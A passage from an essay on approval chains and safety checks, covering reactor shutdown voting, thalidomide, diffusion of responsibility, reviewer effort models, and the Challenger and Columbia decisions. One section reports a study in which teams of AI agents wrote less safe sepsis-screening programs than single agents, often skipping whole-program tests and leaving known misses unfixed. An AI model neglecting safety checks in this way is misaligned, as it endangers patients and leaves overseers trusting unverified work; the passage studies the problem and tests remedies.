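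This system stops by default. Each channel sends a current while its reading is normal and cuts it off when the reading is too high, so a channel that loses power counts as a vote to shut down.

The fourth channel is especially useful during testing, which technicians do while the reactor is running. With only three channels, testing one leaves two. If the system counts the missing channel as a vote to stop, either of the others can shut down the reactor by mistake, which happens 4% of the time in the example above. If the system ignores the missing channel, both of the others must work, and the system misses 2% of dangers. With four channels, the system can ignore one and still have two-of-three voting. Many plants now do this, according to *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a leaflet from Curtiss-Wright, which sells test equipment. Others count the channel under test as a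 vote to stop, so any one of the remaining three can shut down the reactor.

An organisation has the same problem when a signatory goes on leave. It can treat her absence as a refusal, treat it as consent, or appoint enough signatories that the others can provide a good check without her.

Even nuclear regulators sometimes accept a slightly higher risk of missing a danger in exchange for fewer mistaken shutdowns. In 1983 a group of reactor owners asked for changes to the testing rules. The NRC's *Issue 112* records that the changes would probably make the shutdown system available slightly less often, but should also make mistaken shutdowns less frequent. The regulator accepted the proposal with limitations.

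### When silence counts as consent

American drug law once let new drugs go ahead by default, the opposite of the rule for a reactor. Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. The application then took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, as the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular abroad. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, was given the application and thought it had too little evidence of safety.

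On 10 November, just as her time ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes the letter as neither a rejection nor an approval, but it gave her another 60 days. In WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), an FDA historian says the clock restarted several times because she kept asking for evidence. Merrell still had no approval in November 1961, when it told the agency that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug over a possible link to birth defects.

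Kelsey could have blocked thalidomide under either default. But under the 1938 law she had to keep acting to block it, and a reviewer who was ill, overworked or less stubborn might have let it through without deciding that it was safe. A mistake was also hard to reverse. In recollections that the FDA published, Kelsey explained that withdrawing an approved application was "quite a tedious procedure", so it was best to settle every problem first.

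In 1962 Congress changed the default, and a new drug now needs a positive decision from the FDA. The old default was not the only weakness, because a strict rule about sales offers little protection if a company can hand out the product before the rule applies. Merrell had already distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 American patients without approval to sell it. The FDA identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug, some of them from supplies obtained overseas. Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago* that companies routinely sent doctors new drugs to try on patients.

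Treating silence as consent is more reasonable when most proposals are harmless and the authorities can still act later. Under a 1976 US law, companies planning a large merger must notify the competition authorities and usually wait 30 days. If the authorities do nothing, the companies may merge. The authorities can extend the wait by requesting more information, and they can still challenge a completed merger in court.

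### Decisions made against a deadline

A drug no longer goes on the American market automatically when the FDA misses a deadline, but deadlines may still influence what the agency approves. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and promised in return to decide most applications within a set time. By 2008 its target was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law required it to meet the target, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

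Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the New England Journal of Medicine, reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug if the FDA added its strongest warning or the drug left the market. The FDA then found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but replied that the agency's records had missed others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost five to three. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the ratio considerably.

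Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) came to a similar conclusion in a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suggest that reviewers had too little time at the end to work out warnings and ways of managing risks. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link between approval just before a deadline and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had a stake in the result.

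Reviewers may also rush when no formal deadline applies. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before local holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported adverse effects, even after adjustment for disease, market size and other differences. The researchers think regulators were trying to finish pending work, and tended to approve drugs because people notice the number of approvals immediately but the harm only years later.

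The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines is fairly strong, but the evidence that this makes drugs less safe is disputed. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried review could bring their decisions closer to the right standard. But they add that it would make no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that reach the end of the queue in December. One of their proposals is to give some of the drugs approved in busy periods a second review before they go on sale.

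### Breaking a deadlock

The most notorious halt-by-any rule was the liberum veto, used in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth from the mid-seventeenth century to the late eighteenth. Any member of parliament could end the session, and cancel every law it had already passed, by calling out "I do not allow!" A member who objected to one tax could therefore undo unrelated laws, and a foreign government could paralyse the country by bribing one member. Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline.

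Nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose parliaments decided by majority. This saved some sessions, but it meant the country could govern itself only by suspending its normal rules. A veto that stopped a single bill, or delayed it for a year, would have done far less harm. The British House of Lords has had roughly this kind of veto since 1911. It can delay most bills from the House of Commons for about a year, after which the Commons can pass them alone.

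Another way to break a deadlock is to reverse the default. If a committee of ten needs seven votes to adopt a proposal, a five-to-five split defeats it. If the proposal instead takes effect unless seven members vote against it, the same split lets it through. The European Union has used this method, called reverse majority voting, since 2011 for fines on euro countries that break its budget rules. Governments had been reluctant to punish each other, so a fine proposed by the European Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments votes against it.

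Reversing the default gives more power to whoever makes the proposal, but they may not want to use it. In 2016, for example, the European Commission itself recommended cancelling the fines that Spain and Portugal faced. A chair's casting vote or an outside arbiter's decision also ends a deadlock, but a signatory who expects the arbiter to side with her has less reason to compromise.

### Limiting the misuse of a halt

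The simplest safeguard is to require written reasons from anyone who calls a halt, as Kelsey gave when she listed the gaps in Merrell's application. Others can then see what would justify a restart, and it is harder to disguise a bribe or a grudge as a safety concern. But in an emergency the reasons should come after the halt, because someone who has to fill in a form first may act too late. Workers also need to be free to give a reason as vague as "this doesn't sound right".

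A time limit prevents one person from blocking work indefinitely. Suppose one person's halt lapses after a day unless a second person confirms it. If these two people are as reliable as the sensors in the table, they will cause a false stop on 4% of occasions, but one lasting more than a day on only 0.04%. When the danger is real, however, the work will continue after a day about 2% of the time because at least one of them has missed it. This is a sensible trade-off for an office payment system. For work that could kill people, an unresolved halt should stay in force, and the managers who have to investigate it should face the time limit instead. If they disagree, the question should go to someone who did not order the work.

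On Toyota's production lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader for help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, then stops unless they have fixed the problem. A false alarm usually takes only a little of the team leader's time, so workers can pull the cord even when they are unsure.

In 1984 Toyota and General Motors brought this system to a factory in Fremont, California, which General Motors had closed two years earlier. They rehired much of the old workforce, and the factory's cars were soon among the best in General Motors for quality. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the cord itself, because Toyota also changed the training, how teams were organised and how managers treated workers.

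People who stop work also need protection from punishment. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor because a colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put reprimands in their files. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that forbids employers to punish workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help from the authorities. The workers won, but it took six years, so such a legal right is probably not enough to reassure someone who has to decide in a few seconds.

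A right to stop work does not help if nobody recognises the danger. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop a job. On 20 April 2010, a test of the well gave abnormal pressure readings. The crew discussed them, accepted a harmless explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening and killed eleven people.

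## Divided responsibility in sign-off chains

Each signatory in a sign-off chain may check less carefully because others are checking too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A drilling rig has a similar weakness when everyone may stop a job but no particular person has to. If the decision turns out badly, it may also be hard to hold any one signatory responsible, because each contributed only a small part. This difficulty is known as the problem of many hands, and the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described it in a 1980 article.

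Diffusion of responsibility reduces people's effort before a decision, and the problem of many hands makes it hard to assign blame afterwards. An organisation can have either without the other. Two inspectors may both skim a report even though their manager knows whom to blame. Ten people may also work carefully on a project that fails without any one of them having caused the failure.

### How a second reviewer can add nothing

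Suppose that each hour a reviewer spends on a safety report halves the chance that she misses a serious error in it. After one hour she misses it 50% of the time, and after four hours 6%. She has other work, so she keeps reading only if another hour would cut the chance of a miss by at least five percentage points. If she is the only reviewer, she stops after four hours, because a fifth would cut the chance only from 6% to 3%.

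Now a colleague with the same skills and priorities must also sign. If both read for four hours, they both miss the error only 0.4% of the time. But once they have spent four hours between them, the chance that both miss it is already down to 6%, and neither thinks another hour is worthwhile. If they share the work equally, each reads for two hours and misses the error 25% of the time, and the report is no safer than it was with one signature.

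Sharing the blame makes this worse. If each reviewer expects only half the blame she would get alone, an hour of checking must cut the risk by ten percentage points to be worth her time. The pair then stops after three hours in total and misses the error 12.5% of the time, twice as often as one reviewer working alone. Signatories who expect the problem of many hands to protect them therefore have another reason to check less.

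Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, gives a general version of this model. Each member of a team chooses x, her own chance of missing an error, to minimise

a · x · m · B + c(x),

where a is the chance that there is an error, m is the chance that everyone else misses it, B is her punishment if it gets through, and c(x) is the cost of the effort needed to keep her chance of a miss down to x. As the team grows, m falls and each member makes less effort. The team as a whole becomes more reliable only if care becomes expensive quickly enough. More precisely, a 1% cut in x must raise the cost of cutting it further by more than 1%. In the example it rises by exactly 1%, so the second reviewer changes nothing. If long hours tire people, so that the fourth hour is harder than the first, a second reviewer helps.

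Adding a second reviewer can also let more errors through. Suppose that a check is all or nothing, catches 90% of errors, and is worth twice the effort it takes to a reviewer working alone. With two reviewers, neither will want to check if she is sure the other will. If each checks just often enough to leave the other indifferent between checking and not checking, which is 56% of the time, an error gets past both of them 25% of the time, compared with 10% for a lone reviewer. If they agree that only one will check, the figure returns to 10%.

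The drop in performance that cancels a second review is smaller when the reviewers are better.

| One person working alone catches | A pair does no better if each member catches |
|---|---|
| 50% of errors | 29% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 90% |

A pair does worse than one person if each member catches only half as many errors as she would alone. For example, two people who each catch 40% of errors instead of 80% will together catch 64%, if their misses are independent.

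### Experiments on shared duties

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to discuss personal problems over an intercom from separate rooms. The students heard only recordings of the other participants, one of whom then seemed to have a severe seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% reported it before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four were.

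If bystanders act independently at these rates, the chance that at least one reports the seizure in that time is 86% with two bystanders and 84% with five. The extra bystanders did not make a report more likely, and they delayed help. After 45 seconds, the chance that the victim had been helped was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five. These figures are rough because each condition had only 13 to 26 students.

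The students who did nothing were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students who knew that others were listening said this had not affected what they did. If signatories behave similarly, asking them whether they rely on each other will reveal little.

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. The presence of others reduced helping modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation was clearly dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers. Signatories usually know each other, which should weaken the effect, but a flawed proposal rarely looks dangerous.

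Experiments in which people monitor automated systems are closer to a sign-off. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. But the experiment did not measure how hard each person worked, so the crews may have failed for a reason other than reduced effort, such as shared errors.

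*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured effort in a simulated chemical plant control room, where 36 people could check an automated system's 144 decisions against the raw data. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those who thought a partner was monitoring the same system checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. If both had worked independently and as hard as the people who were alone, they would have covered about 137. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the second person, but the observed gain was only about half of what was expected. The two groups reported similar motivation.

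In a follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs again did no better than individuals. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. This is good evidence that people made less effort because nobody would know what each of them had done.

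People working in pairs do not always make less effort, though. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search blurred images for rare target letters, much as radiologists search for tumours. When two people inspected the same images without seeing each other's marks, neither made less effort than someone working alone. Together they found 71% of the targets, while a lone inspector found 40%. In another experiment, second inspectors could see marks that seemed to come from a very reliable colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. These pairs still found far more targets than individuals did.

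The effort model suggests why the results differ. A careful person can check nearly every decision in the chemical plant, which leaves little for a partner to add. An inspector who finds 40% of the targets leaves most of them for someone else, so a second person's effort is still worthwhile. Cymek also describes an experiment in which people checking an already reviewed document spent less time and missed more errors if the earlier reviewer was very reliable, but not if the reviewer was less reliable. Diffusion may therefore be worst in organisations with excellent reviewers. Laboratory studies may understate it, because participants know that researchers are watching. Linda Onnasch, who worked with Cymek on a study of people teamed with a robot, said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts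 with little feedback.

### More guards, less security

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. Every new guard is another insider who might help an attacker. Guards may do less because they expect others to act. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

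Sagan illustrated the second reason with a calculation in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Two or three people then do better than one, but a larger group eventually does worse. For example, if a lone guard stops 90% of intruders and each additional guard lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two guards stop 94% between them, four stop 91% and five stop 83%. The 15% is an assumption, and the experiments do not show whether people keep slackening at that rate as the group grows.

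In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. More staff can also make a two-person rule possible where one guard would otherwise work alone. This seems right, because a second guard adds a safeguard that a lone guard cannot provide, though the benefit of adding a sixth guard to five is much less clear.

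### Teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found a similar problem among AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritize safety over cost. In a team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

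Teams usually wrote less safe programs than single agents using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The researchers caution that this does not prove cause, because they observed the behaviours instead of assigning them.

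Among the remedies tested, making one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points, slightly more than the average gap. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review each other's work.

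The safety lead was less successful on another task, a program that recommends news articles, where it barely improved the average safety score unless the manager also wrote a safety specification for the team. The three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap on that task. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

Unlike signatories in a chain, who all review the same thing, each agent in these teams had its own part of the program, and often nobody checked whether the parts worked safely together. Dividing a review among signatories can leave the same gap.

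### Blame after the event

Thompson (1980) argued that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible, but still worth trying. On the standard view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts a person as a cause if their action would have been necessary had the others not acted.

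If a committee needs three votes and gets five, each member can truthfully say that the proposal would have passed anyway. A rule that everyone must agree weakens this excuse, because any signatory could have stopped the decision by refusing. Ignorance is a better excuse for signatories, since each can say that somebody else was supposed to check the part that failed. Thompson argues that ignorance does not excuse negligence. An executive does not have to foresee which safety procedure a drilling crew will skip, but should know that crews are likely to skip some if the company rewards speed.

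The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Perhaps nobody caused the entire 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but investigators can ask who failed to take a particular precaution. An organisation that gives each signatory a specific question to answer deliberately fragments responsibility to avoid a void.

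Investigators sometimes choose not to identify the individuals responsible for a failure. The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 said that it did not aim to assign individual blame, and one of its chairmen later explained that naming people would have broken up the commission. Thompson (2014) complains in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that, as a result, the commission's report contains phrases such as "analysis was not pooled" without identifying who failed to pool it. Reformers need to know whose job it was before they can redesign that job to prevent a failure.

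Even a thorough investigation may find only small individual faults behind an enormous disaster. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to watch for weaknesses in how the organisation works, and holding them responsible for any they fail to correct or report. These overseers should be independent and well informed, which is difficult because people learn most about an organisation from close colleagues. He acknowledges the irony that this adds more people, though their duties would be more precisely defined.

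### Making signatories answerable

The simplest remedy is to name one person for each question, such as whether the tests were adequate or whether the emergency plan works. The experiment with individual feedback and the example of the AI safety lead both support this, but naming someone may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make airline pilots feel accountable for how they used automation and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who did feel accountable, regardless of the researchers' efforts, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because more careful pilots feel more accountable. A safety lead also needs the power to act. Many people with "safety" in their job title lack that power, although the AI programmer had it.

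When several signatories review the same thing, each may be tempted to rely on the others, as can also happen when several ethics boards review one study. Giving each signatory a separate scope removes this temptation, because nobody else will check that part. But each question then gets only one review, and problems that span more than one scope may get none. An organisation can reduce this danger by making one person responsible for how the parts fit together. For the few questions where a mistake would be catastrophic, it can have two people work separately and assess each on her own findings.

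Asking for written reasons with each signature makes it harder to sign without reading. A signatory can type "Approved" in a second, but she needs some knowledge of the tests to write a paragraph on which ones she examined and what would have changed her mind. Written reasons also give investigators a record of what each person knew. In Cymek's image experiment, inspectors whose marks would go to a colleague spent longer on each image than people working alone, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Written reasons can also become a formality, especially if signatories copy last month's paragraph.

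An organisation can plant known faults in proposals to measure how often its reviewers fail together. These seeded errors also give each reviewer a reason to look. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags, partly because screeners tend to miss things they almost never see. If the organisation records who finds each fault, a reviewer who misses one gets no credit for her partner's catch, so she has nearly as much reason to look as she would alone. The faults must resemble real ones, and someone must make sure that a seeded proposal never goes ahead.

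The American Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, adds personal legal liability to sign-off. The chief executive and the chief financial officer of a listed company must each certify its quarterly and annual reports. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

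An executive who certifies accounts "to their knowledge" can still plead ignorance. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the healthcare company HealthSouth, of charges that included false certification. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy's defence was that subordinates had hidden it from him. Many executives now ask subordinates to certify their own parts of the accounts. This can bring in people who know the figures, but it can also create another long chain of signatures. The effect of certification on fraud is hard to measure because the law that requires it also changed how auditors work and who supervises them.

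### Refusing together

Shared responsibility can also make it easier to refuse. A manager who wants an approval can pressure or replace one named person more easily than five people who all refuse. Someone who would hesitate to block a popular project alone may block it if two colleagues share the consequences. Fischer and colleagues found something similar in emergencies, where the presence of others reduced people's willingness to help less if those others could provide physical support.

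Personal liability may also make a signatory too cautious. If she alone is blamed for a mistaken approval, and nobody notices the good projects she blocks, her safest course is to refuse whenever she has any doubt. Such caution may be right for a decision that could kill thousands of people, but it would be a poor way to handle routine purchases.

An organisation can keep much of the benefit of both arrangements by making people individually responsible for their checks but letting them refuse as a group. Each signatory records her findings under her own name. If the proposal fails, the manager who wanted it hears only that the group refused. Approvals should still carry every signatory's name, because anonymity would also make careless approval easier. In a group of three, though, the manager can probably guess who objected.

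## Signatories who answer to the same superior

A manager who sets a signatory's pay or decides her next job can punish her for objecting if he can guess that she did. When both signatories depend on him, they may approve a decision because he wants them to, whatever each of them thinks, and the decision is then effectively his alone.

Two clerks with the same manager can still check each other for mistakes and theft, but they are a poor check on the manager. A shared superior therefore does the most harm when that superior is the source of the danger, as when a chief executive has promised investors a launch date.

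### Tests of independence

A superior can influence a signatory in at least five ways.

| Channel | Test |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Could the person who wants the approval have picked someone else to give it? |
| Pay | If she refuses, will her bonus, her promotion or her department's budget suffer? |
| Dismissal | Can he remove her, or abolish her post, without anyone else's consent? |
| Information | Can she name an important fact in her review that did not come from the proposer? |
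| Loyalty | Has she ever refused him something he badly wanted, and did she keep her standing afterwards? |

The test for pay has to include budgets. In the early 1960s NASA had an office to check the reliability of its spacecraft, but the human space flight programme funded the office that checked its work. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts, according to the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia (CAIB). A superior can also dismiss a whole committee. Riddle (2026) reported in *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* that the Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees by July 2026.

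Information is probably the easiest channel of influence to overlook. A signatory with a protected job and a separate budget may still see only the slides that the proposer prepared. Loyalty is the hardest to test. A signatory may never have refused because she approves whatever she is given, or because her colleagues have stopped proposing things she would block.

One way to test an approval process is to ask how many signatories a superior would have to win over separately if he decided that a proposal must pass. If all five signatories work for him, the answer may be none. If one of them answers only to the board of directors, he has to persuade at least that person.

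### A bench that may be directed from above

In capital trials before the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, the defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. The political scientist Torun Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, explains this rule as a defence against a ruler who tells the judges how to vote. Judges who follow orders all vote the same way, so a unanimous conviction may show only that the ruler ordered it.

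The model applies to approvals too. With probability λ, a superior has told all n signatories to approve, and they do so even if the proposal is bad. Otherwise, each judges it honestly and independently, and is right with probability p. An outsider sees only how many approved, and wants the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely that result is for a good proposal as for a bad one.

If k people approve and at least one refuses, nobody can have ordered them all to approve, and the ratio is (p/(1 − p))^(2k − n). If everyone approves, it is

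[(1 − λ)pⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ].

The numerator is the chance that a good proposal wins everyone's approval, either because all the signatories judged it freely and correctly or because they were under orders to approve. The denominator is the same chance for a bad proposal. Adding λ, the chance of orders, to both moves the ratio towards 1, where unanimous approval provides no evidence. The effect is large because reviewers who judge freely rarely all make the same mistake. Five of them, each with an accuracy of 0.8, would all approve a bad proposal about three times in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance of orders, nearly every bad proposal with five approvals got them because of orders.

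The table gives the likelihood ratios for an accuracy of 0.8.

| Signatories | All approve, known to be free | All approve, 10% chance of orders | All but one approve | One refusal is better evidence if the chance of orders exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 | 1 | Never |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 | 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 64 | 0.5% |

With five signatories and a 10% chance of orders, a 5–0 vote is slightly weaker evidence than one approval from a person known to be free, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. A 4–1 vote is about 16 times as strong as the 5–0 vote, because the dissent shows that the others could have refused. At this accuracy and chance of orders, no number of unanimous approvals raises the ratio above about 5.2.

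The reversal cannot happen with two signatories. If one approves and the other refuses, their opinions cancel out and the ratio is exactly 1. Two approvals have a ratio above 1 unless orders are certain, so they remain better evidence than a split, though their ratio here is 5 instead of 16.

When every signatory must agree, every proposal that passes is unanimous. The vote count therefore can't show whether the signatories decided freely, so an organisation has to look at appointments, pay and the other channels of influence instead.

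Dewan's basic model assumes that a superior is as likely to order approval of a bad proposal as of a good one. If a superior ordered approval of 10% of good proposals and no bad ones, a 5–0 vote would be the strongest evidence, with a ratio of about 1,234. Dewan shows that the reversal still occurs when the difference is less extreme. With orders for 15% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones, a 5–0 vote has a ratio of 8.5 and a 4–1 vote has a ratio of 57. Inside a company, orders may well be more common for bad proposals, since a superior has no need to pressure people who were going to approve anyway. With orders for 5% of good proposals and 15% of bad ones, the ratio for a 5–0 vote falls to 2.4.

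The model also assumes that orders produce complete agreement. A superior could have one person object for show, and would have good reason to if outsiders distrusted unanimity. Dewan answers that the Sanhedrin recorded each judge's reasons and reconsidered the case overnight, which made dissent hard to stage. The model does not cover a government that packs a constitutional court, because such a government needs only a majority and can leave the dissenters alone.

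Nobody has measured how often signatories in organisations act under orders, and the 10% is only an illustration. But with five signatories, even a one in 200 chance that they are acting under orders is enough to make a lone dissent more reassuring than full agreement. Organisations should therefore take care to keep dissent on the record, though it would be foolish to reject proposals because everyone liked them.

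### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings in one of its booster rockets had failed to seal a joint in the cold weather. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under contract to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and managers at both had certified them as ready.

Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, signed the company's certificate on 9 January. Six days later he and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, signed an endorsement. Neither document mentioned the O-rings, although Mulloy had imposed a formal launch constraint in July 1985 because of O-ring damage and then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior shuttle managers above Marshall did not know about the constraint or the waivers, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle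 Challenger Accident.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, told Marshall in a teleconference that the shuttle should not fly below 53°F, the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Kilminster agreed that he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled. Mulloy complained that such a limit might mean waiting until April, though he doubted that anyone in Utah heard him.

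Hardy added that he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. This gave the contractor an effective veto, so the launch could go ahead only if Thiokol changed its mind.

Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using sketches and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice president then made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster returned to the call, recommended a launch, and faxed a statement he had signed.

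Lund and Kilminster had both refused earlier in the evening, but they reversed themselves in a meeting that Mason led. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Lund explained it differently, testifying that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that the joint would fail, because it had survived earlier flights.

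Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. Some testimony suggested that he had been expected to sign the recommendation. Mulloy said he knew of no request for McDonald to sign it, and that Kilminster signed all the flight readiness documents.

Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware. Hardy was that director's deputy, so a Marshall safety officer who attended and sided with Thiokol's engineers would have contradicted the deputy head of his own directorate.

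When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody did. The next morning Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. The launch director and the two top shuttle managers heard nothing about the dispute.

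This account relies mostly on the commission. *Power to Explore*, the Marshall center's own history, says the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people at both organisations had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal, and that they broke no rules that night. The commission's finding that managers on both sides did not think the damage critical partly supports her. Separate reporting lines would not have corrected that belief if everyone had shared it. But the engineers who knew the joint best did not share it that evening, and separate lines might have carried their objections to someone who could stop the launch.

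### A separate technical authority

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. Its investigators again found that safety had lost out to cost and schedule, and they recommended an independent technical authority. Warwick's news report quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under the recommendation, which Spaceflight Now reproduces, only the authority could grant waivers from technical standards, so Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

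In response, NASA set up an engineering and safety centre that does its own tests and reviews, which also addresses the information channel. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health, and its management rules require it to fund them independently of the programmes they check. Someone who disagrees with a decision can register a formal dissent, which goes up through both the programme's managers and the technical authorities, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary.

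The two reporting lines therefore still meet, as they must in any organisation with one person at the top. This is an improvement because they meet higher up, under someone who oversees many programmes and has less at stake in any one launch.

The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested these arrangements in 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station carrying two astronauts. The crew recovered four and docked, and NASA then spent the summer debating whether to bring the astronauts home in the same capsule. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes NASA's investigation report, released in February 2026. Some interviewees felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe, almost exactly as Lund had described 38 years earlier. One compared making the opposing case to "pushing a rock uphill".

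The dissenters got their way, and NASA returned the capsule empty. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for controlling one direction of movement. But before the launch, NASA had accepted the risk of thruster failures without resolving the cause of those on both earlier test flights.

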